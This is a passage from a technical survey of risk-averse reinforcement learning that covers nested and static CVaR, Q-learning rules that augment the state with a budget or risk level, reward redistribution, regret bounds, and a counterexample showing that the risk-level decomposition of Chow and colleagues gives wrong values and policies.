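How much this matters depends on whether anyone reassesses the risk midway. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the principle that later stages should not change the original policy "rather vague", because it doesn't specify which criterion applies at those stages. A static-CVaR agent never reverses its plan if it keeps judging its choices by the original goal, but a hospital or an investment fund that reviews its position every month may well reverse its plan.

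The other argument for nested risk is that it protects against a wrong model. Under static CVaR, an adversary can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/α, while under nested CVaR it can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step. At α = 0.5, it can raise the probability that a fair coin pays 0 from 0.5 to 1 on every toss, which is why the score is 0.

A designer can use this to choose α. If the true chance of a 0 might be as high as 0.6, setting α to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, gives ten flips a score of 40, the mean of ten flips of that worse coin. *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods* notes the link to robust dynamic programming and adds that Markov risk measures don't require an explicit set of candidate models for each state and action. However, the adversary can only reweight transitions the model already allows, so this approach doesn't account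 for dangers the model omits.

The adversary can also stop an episode from ending. In the previous section's example, an agent in one state receives −1 at every step and then leaves with probability one half. At α = 0.8, the adversary can raise the chance of staying to 0.625, and the score falls from −2 to about −2.7. At α = 0.5, it can make the agent stay forever, and the score is minus infinity. Çavuş and Ruszczyński call a system risk-transient if its nested risk stays finite over an infinite horizon, and derive conditions for this.

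### Why one sampled next state is not enough

As with ERM, the CVaR of a single sampled outcome is that outcome. If a coin flip pays 0 or 10, the agent's single-sample estimates of CVaR at 0.5 average 5, but the correct value is 0. Averaging more of these estimates reduces the noise but doesn't move the average towards 0. Entropic Q-learning avoids this bias with a loss function that works with single samples.

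Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule works in a similar way. It multiplies the surprise z by 1 − κ if z is positive and by 1 + κ if z is negative. With κ = 0.5, the entry for a coin flip settles at 2.5, because there a payment of 10 raises the entry by 0.5 × 7.5 times the step size and a payment of 0 lowers it by the same amount, 1.5 × 2.5 times the step size. Ten flips score 25. The value at which the increase and decrease balance is an expectile, which is elicitable.

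Shen and colleagues extended the rule to other functions u. They define the score of a random outcome X as the number m for which the average of u(X − m) equals a chosen level x₀, and they update the table by

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [u(z) − x₀].

Single samples are enough here because the condition on m is an ordinary average. The table converges with probability 1 to the solution of the nested Bellman equation if the slope of u stays between two positive constants and the usual conditions on visits and step sizes hold. The exponential function violates the slope condition, so Shen and colleagues truncate it. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) proves convergence for tabular methods in a discounted exponential formulation that Porteus introduced in 1975.

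Shen and colleagues tested their rule as a model of human choice. They had 30 volunteers play 80 rounds of a three-step investment game, and the rule fitted the choices much better than ordinary Q-learning or a version that transforms each reward. Most volunteers were risk-averse about better-than-expected results and risk-seeking about worse ones. The experiment didn't test whether an artificial agent using the rule avoids losses.

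### An extra action for CVaR

CVaR has no suitable u, but it is the maximum, over a number η, of an ordinary average. Yu and Shen turned this into a learning method by letting the agent choose η as an additional action. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and sets η to its guess of the next reward's α-quantile. For pure CVaR, it then receives η, discounted by one step, minus 1/α times any shortfall of the next reward below η. The expected total of these altered rewards is the risk-averse score, so any method that maximises expected total reward can learn the policy. The state must include the previous η, and the Bellman update is a contraction.

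The drawback is a weaker objective. Yu and Shen use expected conditional risk measures, which apply a mixture of the mean and CVaR to each individual reward, given the state before it, and then average over those states. This misses any risk that is settled by the time the agent reaches the state before the reward. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to a rich or a poor state. Neither pays anything on arrival, but one step later the rich state pays 10 and the poor state pays 0. Each payment is certain once the agent knows its state, so the undiscounted score is 5, the plain mean. Nested CVaR at 0.5 gives 0.

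Yu and Shen trained a deep Q-network with α = 0.05 on two small problems. In one, a chain of ten states, the agent chose at each step between a reward with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 4 and a safer one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. It chose the safer reward at all four positive weights on CVaR, from 0.25 to 1. This choice is correct, but the test is not demanding because the safer reward is better for any weight above about 0.06.

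The other problem was a seven-state walk. Ending on the left gives a mean reward of 7.28 with a long lower tail, and ending on the right gives a steady 5.5. The risk-averse agents went right. The risk-neutral agent should have gone left but wavered between the two directions, so it had not learned its own task and was a poor baseline.

### Mini-batch risk measures

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025, revised November 2026) deals with the bias by changing the risk measure again. The method draws a small fixed number N of independent next states and applies a coherent measure to their N values. The new measure is the average result over all such draws. It is also coherent, and a single batch of N draws gives an unbiased estimate of it by definition.

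The simplest version takes the worst of the N values. With N = 2, a coin flip scores 2.5, because both draws pay 10 only a quarter of the time, and ten flips score 25. The gamble from the first section, which pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 otherwise, scores 10.5 with N = 2 and about 6.5 with N = 3. An agent choosing between this gamble and a sure 10 therefore takes the gamble with N = 2 and refuses it with N = 3. N is part of the goal, so raising it makes the agent more cautious, not the estimate more accurate. Designers can set intermediate levels of caution by mixing the worst value with the mean.

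The method needs N independent outcomes of the same action in the same state. A simulator can supply them, but a robot that has just taken a step can't go back and take it again. In a small problem, an agent might collect the outcomes over several visits to the state, but in a large one it may never visit the same state twice.

### Multipattern decision processes and the regret bound

For large problems, Ruszczyński and Zhang describe each state-action pair by d non-negative features that add up to 1. Their multipattern model has d unknown coherent risk measures, called patterns, that all state-action pairs share. The risk of a state-action pair is the average of the patterns, weighted by the pair's features, and its immediate reward is also linear in the features. Every Q-value is then a weighted sum of features, so the agent learns only d weights for each time step. The model is always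 exact if every state-action pair has its own feature, but then there are as many weights to learn as Q-values. Using fewer features means assuming that the problem's risks and rewards have this structure.

Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, fitting the weights by regularised least squares. Each target is the observed reward plus the risk score of a stored batch. The algorithm also adds a bonus to actions whose features it has rarely seen, to encourage exploration. The agent then plays the episode, drawing N next states at each step and continuing from one of them at random.

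Regret is the total, over K episodes, of the gap between the best possible nested score and the score of the policy in use. For episodes of H steps and N of at least 2, Ruszczyński and Zhang proved that, with high probability, regret is at most of the order of

d^(3/2) · H · N^(H−1) · √K,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K, as it does in risk-neutral learning, but the factor N^(H−1) is severe. With N = 2, each extra step doubles the bound, and the agent needs four times as many episodes for the same guarantee. Between 8 and 20 steps, the factor rises from 128 to about 524,000, which means more than 16 million times as many episodes.

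The factor comes from the same compounding that brought the coin flips down to 0. Taking the worst of N draws can count an error in the next state's value up to N times, and this multiplication repeats at each step back to the first. Mixing in the mean reduces the factor per step, from 2 to 1.5 with N = 2 and equal weights. Growth with the horizon is still exponential, and Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that no algorithm can avoid this in general, citing a lower bound that Fei and colleagues proved for entropic risk. An upper bound can still be loose for a particular problem.

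### Two experiments

Ruszczyński and Zhang first tested the method on an assignment problem. Eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time, and the agent assigns each to one of eight workers of differing quality. The reward is the job's value times the worker's quality. In a noisier version, the agent instead receives the job's full value with a probability equal to the worker's quality. The best risk-neutral policy is known exactly and earns 2.4492 on average. After 5,000 episodes in the noisier version, the learned risk-neutral policy earned 2.4486.

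They also tried a faster variant that usually reuses its earlier choice of best action for each stored state. It earned 2.4488 and cut training time from 1,907 to 835 seconds. They used this variant in the risk-averse tests, with N = 2 and equal weight on the mean and the worse draw. The bandit figures below, from their second experiment, are for the eight-step version of the problem.

| Problem | Mean, risk-neutral | Mean, risk-averse | Standard deviation, risk-neutral | Standard deviation, risk-averse |
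|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, fixed rewards | 2.449 | 2.432 | 0.608 | 0.585 |
| Assignment, noisy rewards | 2.452 | 2.427 | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Bandit, eight steps | 13.01 | 12.96 | 2.41 | 2.34 |

In the assignment problem, the agent gave up about 1% of its average reward and reduced the standard deviation by 1% to 4%. Ruszczyński and Zhang say the effect is small because the problem leaves little room to control risk. They also derived the exact risk-averse policy for fixed rewards, but they reported the spread of total rewards rather than the nested score the agent was maximising.

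In the bandit problem, the agent divides three units of capital among five options with unknown average payoffs and updates its beliefs at each step. Over four steps, the risk-averse agent had a lower standard deviation and sometimes also a higher mean, especially when its initial beliefs were far off. Ruszczyński and Zhang suggest that caution compensated for a crude set of features, which would fit the view of nested risk as protection against a wrong model. Over eight steps, the advantage in the mean disappeared.

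The regret theorem doesn't apply to these runs. Its proof doesn't cover the faster variant, and for the assignment problem it requires an exploration bonus with a coefficient in the hundreds, while the experiments used 0.1. The runs show that the method can learn useful policies over four to eight steps, but they don't test the long horizons at which the bound becomes so large.

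## CVaR with a running total added to the state

Nested risk gives CVaR a Bellman equation by changing the goal. The alternative is to keep the static goal and add the reward collected so far to the agent's state. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the use of enlarged states in risk-averse problems back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility. Bäuerle and Ott applied this idea to CVaR in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), and *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) credits them with the first solution to that problem. Their method is exact, but it gives a learning agent almost no usable feedback, and a fix appeared only in 2026.

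### A threshold turns CVaR into an average

The method starts from one of the formulas for CVaR in the first section. For a random return X,

CVaR_α[X] = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

The number b is a threshold, and max(b − X, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses it. The best b is the α-quantile of the return. An agent has to choose a policy as well as a threshold, and since both choices are maximisations, it can make them in either order:

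best CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/α) · (lowest expected shortfall below b) }.

For a fixed b, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary average, which dynamic programming can do. The shortfall depends on the total return, so the agent must know how much of the threshold is still missing. This remaining budget starts at b, and after a reward r it becomes

b′ = (b − r)/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the budget in the units of the next step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that still needs 10 and receives 1 needs another 9 in today's terms, which is 10 in tomorrow's. If W(s,b) is the lowest expected shortfall from state s with budget b, then

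W(s,b) = min over a of γ · E[W(S′, b′)].

This is a Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s, b). Bäuerle and Ott, who write in terms of costs, proved that no policy using the full history can do better than the best policy that uses only this pair. They call the budget a "sufficient statistic". The method is still in use. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to rewards inferred from human judgements, and *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) bounds the regret of a learner that tracks the budget.

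### A two-stage example

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −5 or +15 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, α is 0.5, and the agent makes its choice in the same state whichever reward it received first.

An agent that never gambles ends with 0 or 10, so its worst half of episodes averages 0. If it always gambles, it ends with −5, 5, 15 or 25, and the worst half again averages 0. Tossing a coin to decide whether to gamble doesn't help, because every policy that ignores the first reward has a CVaR of 0.

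An agent that gambles only after receiving 0 ends with 10 half the time, −5 a quarter of the time and 15 a quarter of the time. Its worst half consists of all the −5 episodes and half of the 10 episodes, so its CVaR is 2.5. No policy that depends only on the current state can achieve a CVaR this high.

The threshold method finds this policy without comparing whole policies. With b = 10, an agent that received 0 still needs 10. Taking the sure 0 leaves a shortfall of 10, while the gamble leaves 15 or 0, an average of 7.5, so the agent gambles. An agent that received 10 has a budget of 0. The sure 0 leaves no shortfall and the gamble leaves 2.5 on average, so it declines. Other thresholds lead to other choices:

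| Threshold b | Choice after 0 | Choice after 10 | Expected shortfall | Score, b − shortfall/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sure 0 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Either | Either | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Gamble | Sure 0 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 15 | Gamble | Either | 7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | Gamble | Gamble | 11.25 | −2.5 |

The highest score is 2.5, at b = 10. The score is flat between b = 0 and b = 5, so a hill-climbing search that starts there finds no uphill direction. Bäuerle and Ott point out that the outer problem can have several peaks. But the score is continuous, changing by at most 1 + 1/α per unit of b, so a fine enough scan will find the best threshold.

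### What the budget does to behaviour

After a first reward of 0, this agent gambles because the episode is already mostly in the worst half, where CVaR is a plain average and the gamble's mean of 5 makes it attractive. In other problems, with different stakes, a bad start makes the best policy more careful.

Carrying a budget also helps the agent follow its original plan. In the previous section's example, an agent that applied CVaR afresh after losing the first coin flip took a sure 4 instead of a second flip for 0 or 10. An agent that carries a budget of 10 past the loss compares a shortfall of 6 with an average shortfall of 5 and takes the flip, as it originally planned. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could fix b instead of α. The goal is then to minimize the average shortfall from a stated target, which is easy to explain where a natural target exists and requires no search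 over thresholds.

Static CVaR can fail to penalise avoidable costs. Once even the worst continuation meets the threshold, every action has a shortfall of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, half of all episodes incur an unavoidable discounted cost of 0.4. At α = 0.5 those episodes make up the entire tail, so CVaR is the same whether the agent incurs no cost in the other half or an avoidable cost of 0.2. Breaking ties in favour of the higher mean return would avoid that extra cost without lowering CVaR.

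They also computed optimal policies for a small casino problem. A gambler starts with 5 units, plays five games with a winning probability of 0.8, and chooses a whole-number stake before each. Betting everything every time maximises the mean but ends with either 160 or nothing. For each policy they simulated 100,000 rounds and estimated the CVaR of the final capital:

| α | Bet everything | Optimal policy for this α | Never bet |
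|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 36.91 | 5.00 |
| 0.508 | 0.00 | 12.31 | 5.00 |
| 0.186 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.080 | 0.00 | 5.36 | 5.00 |
| 0.025 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

When α is about one half, the optimal policy has a tail average more than double that of a gambler who never bets. When α falls to 0.025, not betting is best. Bäuerle and Ott describe the computation as "quite hard" even for five games, because each threshold has its own decision problem and the thresholds run from 0 to 400 in their formulation.

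### Why the exact method does not teach a learner

A learner could in principle run Q-learning on the pair (s, b). The inner objective is an average, so single samples are unbiased, which avoids the difficulty that nested CVaR has with sampled next states. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies three other obstacles, one of which is that the budget is continuous, so no finite table can cover it.

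The agent also gets its feedback late. Rewards only change the budget, so the Bellman equation for W has no reward term, and the agent learns what its actions were worth only when the episode ends and the shortfall is known. In a task without an end, it never gets this feedback. Much of the feedback is also uninformative, because the shortfall is zero in roughly a fraction 1 − α of episodes, as Kim and Min (2026) note in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*. At α = 0.05, about 19 episodes in 20 would return the same signal whatever the agent did.

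The remaining obstacle is that the Bellman equation has more than one solution. The zero function is a solution because both sides are zero when W is zero everywhere. Muni and colleagues prove that it is the only bounded solution, but the true W is unbounded. For example, if γ = 0.5 and an episode ends with a budget of 4 that the agent can no longer fill, the shortfall is 4. One step later the budget is 8 and is weighted by a half, and a step after that it is 16 and is weighted by a quarter. The discounted value stays at 4 only because W grows without limit as the budget does.

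Bäuerle and Ott avoided the zero solution by considering only functions with the right shape. Among other conditions, W must never fall as the budget rises, and it must grow one for one with the budget once the budget is large. Value iteration can start from W = max(b, 0), which satisfies these conditions, and the updates preserve them. In a table with a largest budget, however, the conditions cannot be maintained, because the budget stops growing at the table's upper edge while discounting continues. Repeated sweeps then multiply the values by γ until every entry is zero and all actions look equally good. There is also no obvious way to keep a neural network to the required shape.

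### Redistributing the reward

The repair is to subtract the part of W that grows without limit. Define U(s,b) = max(b, 0) − W(s,b), which is the amount of the initial shortfall that the agent can expect to remove. Putting W = max(b, 0) − U into the Bellman equation, and using γ · max(b′, 0) = max(b − r, 0), gives

U(s,b) = max over a of E[ max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0) + γ · U(S′, b′) ].

The equation now has a reward at every step, equal to the reduction in the outstanding shortfall. Muni and colleagues write this reward as z₋ − (r + z)₋, where z = −b and x₋ means max(−x, 0). Rewarding each step this way is a form of potential-based reward shaping, a standard technique that changes when rewards arrive without changing which policy is best.

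The new rewards add up to the right total because they telescope. Discounted to the start, the reward at step t is γᵗ max(b_t, 0) − γᵗ⁺¹ max(b_{t+1}, 0), so each term cancels against the next one. Only the two ends remain:

max(b, 0) − max(b − total return, 0).

For a fixed b, max(b, 0) is constant, so maximising this sum is the same as minimising the shortfall. CVaR is then the maximum over b of b − (1/α)[max(b, 0) − U(s₀, b)], where s₀ is the initial state.

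In the two-stage example with b = 10, a first reward of 10 counts in full because it closes the gap. After a first reward of 0, a gamble that wins 15 counts as 10 because the gap is 10, and a loss counts as −5. The gamble is therefore worth 2.5 and the sure payment 0. After a first reward of 10, a win of 15 counts as 0 and a loss still counts as −5, so the gamble is worth −2.5. The agent now sees the value of each choice when making it. Overall, U is 6.25, and the CVaR is 10 − (10 − 6.25)/0.5 = 2.5, as before.

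Muni and colleagues illustrate the discounted case with γ = 0.5, b = 0, and rewards of +1, −3, +1 and then zeros.

| Step | Reward | Budget before | Budget after | Old reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward counts as 0 because the threshold is already met, but it builds a reserve of 2 for the next step. The loss of 3 uses up that reserve, so only the remaining 1 counts. With discounting, the redistributed rewards add up to −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. This equals the discounted return, which is 0.25 below the threshold of 0.

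### A contraction on all bounded functions

A redistributed reward is never larger in absolute value than the reward it replaces, so if ordinary rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, U lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). Muni and colleagues prove that applying the new Bellman update to any two bounded functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Value iteration therefore converges to the true U from any bounded starting guess, whatever its shape, including a table of zeros.

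They also prove that budgets outside the range of possible returns need no separate treatment. An agent whose budget is above every possible return will always fall short, so it maximises its mean return. If the budget is below every possible return, the agent can't fall short, and U is 0. U doesn't change with the budget in either region, so an algorithm can replace any budget outside the range with the nearest endpoint without affecting the new solution, although doing this would have broken the old one.

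Between the edges the budget is still continuous. Muni and colleagues place an evenly spaced grid over the range and round each new budget to a grid point. With spacing Δ, the error in U is at most γΔ/(1 − γ), and the error in the best CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

If all rewards are zero or negative, rounding the budget up makes the agent assume that it is further behind than it is, so the computed score is a lower bound on the policy's true CVaR. Rounding down gives an upper bound on the best possible CVaR. A designer who runs both versions can see how much CVaR the policy might be losing because of the grid.

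The bound requires many grid points for small α and long horizons. With rewards between −10 and 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, guaranteeing a CVaR within 1 of the optimum takes about 180,000 grid points. With γ = 0.99 it takes almost 20 million, because the range of returns and the accumulated rounding error each grow tenfold.

The floor and ceiling depend on the sign of the rewards. When every reward is a cost, a higher budget can only lower U, so rounding up always errs on the cautious side. When every reward is a gain, the same results hold with the rounding reversed. If the rewards include both costs and gains, rounding could err in either direction. The contraction holds whatever the signs of the rewards.

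Subtracting a constant from every reward can make them all non-positive, and Bäuerle and Ott had already used the same method for negative costs. The subtraction shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount, but only if every episode has the same discounted number of steps. In a task with a goal, the agent must therefore keep receiving the negative constant after reaching the goal, or the shift gives it an incentive to finish early. The shift also widens the range of budgets the grid must cover.

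### Q-learning for every budget at once

The learning method of Muni and colleagues keeps a table q(s,b,a) and adjusts it after each observed transition from s to s′ with reward r:

q(s,b,a) ← q(s,b,a) + η [ max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0) + γ · max over a′ of q(s′,b′,a′) − q(s,b,a) ].

Because the environment's response does not depend on the budget, and the agent can calculate b′ for any b, one transition updates the entries for every budget on the grid. If a gamble pays 15, the agent records a reward of 0 for b = 0, 10 for b = 10 and 15 for b = 20. During training, each episode starts from a random budget so that the agent tries behaviour suited to different thresholds.

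The table converges with probability 1 to the solution for the chosen grid if the step sizes meet the usual conditions and every state-action pair occurs infinitely often. The pairs need not occur infinitely often with each budget, because the updates cover all budgets. After training, the agent scans the grid for the best initial budget at a given α. It can repeat the scan for another α without further learning, whereas the policies of the nested methods are tied to one risk setting.

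When all rewards are costs, the feedback is less dense than the formula suggests. Returns are then negative, and so is the best threshold, which acts as an allowance. With b = −20 and no discounting, the redistributed reward is zero until the agent's costs total 20, and every cost after that counts in full. When α is small, most episodes stay within the allowance, so all their redistributed rewards for that budget are zero. Updating all budgets together partly compensates, since an episode that stays within an allowance of 20 may exceed one of 10 and produce nonzero rewards for that budget.

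### Results in a grid world

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 4 by 5 cells, where a robot has to travel from a start to a goal past craters. Each step costs 1, a crater cell costs 10, and the robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.75. The discount factor is 0.9. They used 5,000 budget values between −110 and 110, which increases the table from 80 entries to 400,000. They trained for 75,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds and ran every final policy 10,000 times, at levels of α from 0.01 to 1.

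At most risk levels, Q-learning matched value iteration, which uses the known transition probabilities. The Q-table had settled after about 50,000 training iterations. The exception was α between 0.5 and 0.6, where results varied more between runs. In this range the best policy changes from a short route along the bottom of the grid to a longer, safer one, and the two policies are hard to tell apart from samples because their scores are nearly equal. At small α, both methods found policies with a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. The crater counts were discounted, as in the objective. The discounted penalty for a crater at the tenth step after the start is only about 3.5, so an agent trained on this objective does less to avoid late craters than it would if all craters counted equally.

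The upper and lower scores moved closer together as the grid became finer, as the theory predicts, but the guarantee for the main experiment is loose. With a spacing of 0.044, the possible error in CVaR is about 0.8 at α = 0.5, 4 at α = 0.1 and 40 at α = 0.01, when all returns lie between −100 and 0. At the most cautious setting, the agreement between the two methods is better evidence than the bound, though both used the same grid and would share any error it causes.

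The experiment shows that the algorithm reaches the right answer in a small problem. It doesn't measure how much redistribution speeds up learning, because the comparison doesn't include Q-learning with the old end-of-episode feedback.

### Splitting the tail into a probability and a value

Kim and Min did include such a baseline when they tested a different repair. They learn two functions for each state, action and budget b. The first, g, is the probability that the remaining return will be at or below the budget. The second, f, is the expected remaining return with outcomes above the budget counted as zero. The expected shortfall is g · b − f, and the agent picks the action that minimizes it. The Bellman equation for f adds each reward as it arrives, multiplied by the estimated probability that the episode will end below the threshold. The agent again gets feedback at every step, but it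 must learn two functions. The theory covers only tasks of fixed length and assumes that no single return has positive probability, which rules out the two-stage example.

In their first test, the agent receives a random reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then chooses twice between a risky and a safe option. The risk-neutral policy always takes the risky option and has a CVaR of 1.96 at α = 0.1. The best policy reaches 2.50. It takes the safe option at the first choice if the random reward was below about −0.2, and at the second if the total so far is below about 1.1. Unlike in the two-stage example, the best policy here is more cautious after a bad start. The new method reached 2.45. Q-learning with end-of-episode feedback was erratic over ten runs and settled on a worse policy, although Kim and Min say that it would converge too under ideal conditions.

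The second test was an 8 by 10 grid with obstacles that carried a penalty of about 50. The new method had a CVaR of −55.84, against −58.37 for the risk-neutral policy and −53.34 for the best possible policy, so it closed half of the gap. It had to start from data collected by a risk-neutral policy, and without that data it failed to find a good route. The method also randomised its starting budget, unlike the baseline's published procedure, so some of its advantage may come from better exploration rather than from the two new functions.

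Both repairs have so far been tested only with tables. The contraction result of Muni and colleagues holds for any bounded function. They expect a neural network to take the continuous budget as an input, which would remove the grid and the restriction on signs. Deep agents that learn whole return distributions already use the same added variable. But the convergence theorem does not apply to a network, which must also be accurate at budgets where few episodes fall short.

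## CVaR with a risk level added to the state: a method that proved wrong

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) added the current risk level to the state instead of the running total from the previous section. The running total gives exact answers, but its range depends on the rewards and the horizon. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels would suit any problem. One value function was also meant to give the best policy for every α. Several other planning and learning methods adopted the idea, but in 2023 Hau and colleagues proved that it can produce the wrong value and the wrong policy, however fine the grid.

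### A correct way to split CVaR

The method starts from a decomposition that Pflug and Pichler published in final form in 2016. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy and moves to state s with probability p_s. For the return X,

CVaR_α[X] = min over w of Σ w_s · CVaR_{α_s}[X | s], where α_s = α · w_s / p_s.

The weights w_s are the altered state probabilities that CVaR's adversary chooses. They add up to 1, and none may exceed p_s/α. At the minimum, w_s is the fraction of the worst episodes that pass through s, and α_s is the fraction of the episodes through s that are among the worst.

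The best policy in the previous section's two-stage example gambles for −5 or 15 only if the first reward was 0 rather than 10. At α = 0.5, the tail contains half of each branch's episodes, so each branch gets a risk level of 0.5. At that level, the CVaR is −5 for the branch that gambles and 10 for the other. Their average is 2.5, which matches the direct calculation.

The level usually rises after bad news, because a larger share of the ways the episode could continue then belongs to the tail, and falls after good news. At level 1, CVaR is the plain mean. The level also records how much of the total factor of 1/α the adversary has left for the rest of the episode.

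Repeating the split at each step gives the exact static CVaR of a fixed policy. This part of the method is sound, and Hau and colleagues gave a new, short proof of it.

### Where the error enters

Chow and colleagues wanted the best policy, so they added a maximum over actions. With y as the current risk level, their Bellman equation for rewards is

V(s,y) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over w of Σ w_{s′} · V(s′, y · w_{s′} / P(s′|s,a)) }.

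The update is a contraction. Because y · V(s,y) is convex in y, a computer can store this product at a few risk levels y and interpolate between them. Chow and colleagues bounded the interpolation error and tested the method on a grid world with 3,312 states.

The mistake is in the order of two operations. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then chooses the weights that hurt it most. In the Bellman equation, the adversary chooses the weights first, and the agent picks the best action for the level that results. Moving second can only help the agent, so

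max over policies of (min over weights) ≤ min over weights of (max over policies).

The two sides are equal if the problem has a saddle point, meaning a policy and a set of weights that are each the best response to the other. The 2015 proof assumed that such a pair always exists.

### A two-state counterexample

Hau and colleagues disproved this with a one-decision problem. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

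If the agent takes the sure 0, its return is 0 or 10, and the worst half averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half of episodes consists of all the losses, with a total probability of 0.2, and returns of 10 for the other 0.3. The CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, and randomising between the actions can't improve on it.

The decomposition gives the same two answers when it evaluates each action separately. In this problem, the risk level in state 1 equals the weight on state 1:

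| Weight on state 1 | Gamble | Sure 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The method minimises the last column and gets 4, which no policy can achieve. To hurt an agent that takes the sure 0, the adversary must put all the weight on state 1. In the Bellman equation, the agent would respond to that weight by gambling, for an average of 40, so the adversary chooses 0.6 instead. A real agent can't switch actions this way because the weight is only hypothetical.

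A finer grid doesn't help, because 4 is the exact minimum over all weights from 0 to 1. The error bound in the 2015 paper limits the distance between the grid's answer and the solution of the Bellman equation. As the grid gets finer, the answer approaches that solution, which is itself wrong.

The method also overestimates the best achievable CVaR in the previous section's two-stage example. With separate states for the two first rewards, it computes 3.33, while the true value is 2.5.

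### A wrong policy as well as a wrong value

In the two-state problem, the two actions tie at level 0.6, so the agent may pick the right one by luck. Hau and colleagues therefore built a second problem in which the method's choice is always wrong at α = 0.5. State 2 now gives a reward of 200. State 1 offers a certain reward of 0, a medium gamble that yields 400 or −100 with equal probability, and a large gamble that yields 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 otherwise.

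| Action in state 1 | CVaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Medium gamble | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| Large gamble | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| Value the method computes | 0 | 100 | 133 |

At α = 0.5, the method computes a value of 100 and chooses the sure 0 or the large gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. It never chooses the medium gamble, which would give 50, because one of the other two actions scores higher at every risk level in state 1.

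There is no limit to how much the agent can lose this way. At α = 0.4, the method may choose the large gamble, whose CVaR is −50, over the medium gamble, whose CVaR is 12.5. If the large gamble's stakes rise from 600 to 6,000, its CVaR falls to about −1,740, but the method still computes a value of 75. Hau and colleagues also showed that, with suitable rewards and probabilities, the method can choose a bad policy at any α strictly between 0 and 1.

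### Q-learning with the same error

Chow and colleagues expected versions of their method that learn from samples to work as well. Stanko and Macek built one in *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They first made the planning method faster by replacing the linear program it solved at each step. The slope of y · CVaR_y at any level y is the y-quantile of the return, so each stored curve describes a probability distribution. Their replacement converts the next states' curves into distributions, merges them and converts the result back, in time proportional to the number of transitions and grid points.

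For learning, they had to estimate CVaR from single samples, which is possible because CVaR becomes an ordinary average once the quantile is known. Stanko and Macek therefore keep two running estimates, V for the quantile and C for CVaR. In the simplest case, where the agent samples one reward r at a time, the updates with step size η are

V ← V + η [1 − (1 if r ≤ V, otherwise 0)/α]

C ← (1 − η) C + η [V + min(r − V, 0)/α].

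The gamble from the first section pays 20 with probability 0.9 and loses 30 otherwise. At α = 0.2, V settles at 20, because below 20 the upward steps outweigh the downward ones. C then averages 20 for a win and 20 − 50/0.2 = −230 for a loss, weighted by their probabilities, which gives −5, the correct CVaR. These estimates converge under the usual conditions on step sizes.

The full algorithm stores V and C for every state, action and risk level. To build a target, it separately picks the action with the highest C in the next state for each risk level. This step carries over the planning method's error.

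In the two-state problem, the sure 0 in state 1 has a flat curve, while the gamble's curve falls to −20 at y = 0.4 and then rises to 40 at y = 1. The higher of the two curves is 0 up to y = 0.6 and then rises with a slope of 100. This is the curve of a payment that is 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Neither action produces that distribution, which combines the safety of the sure 0 with some of the gamble's winnings. When it is merged with state 2, the worst half of the outcomes consists of 0s and 10s and averages 4.

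More data would make the learner more certain of the 4. Stanko and Macek also turned the update into a loss function for a deep network, and their agent learned to avoid risk from raw screen pixels. An agent can learn to avoid risk in this way even if its policy is not optimal for static CVaR.

### The EVaR version fails even for a fixed policy

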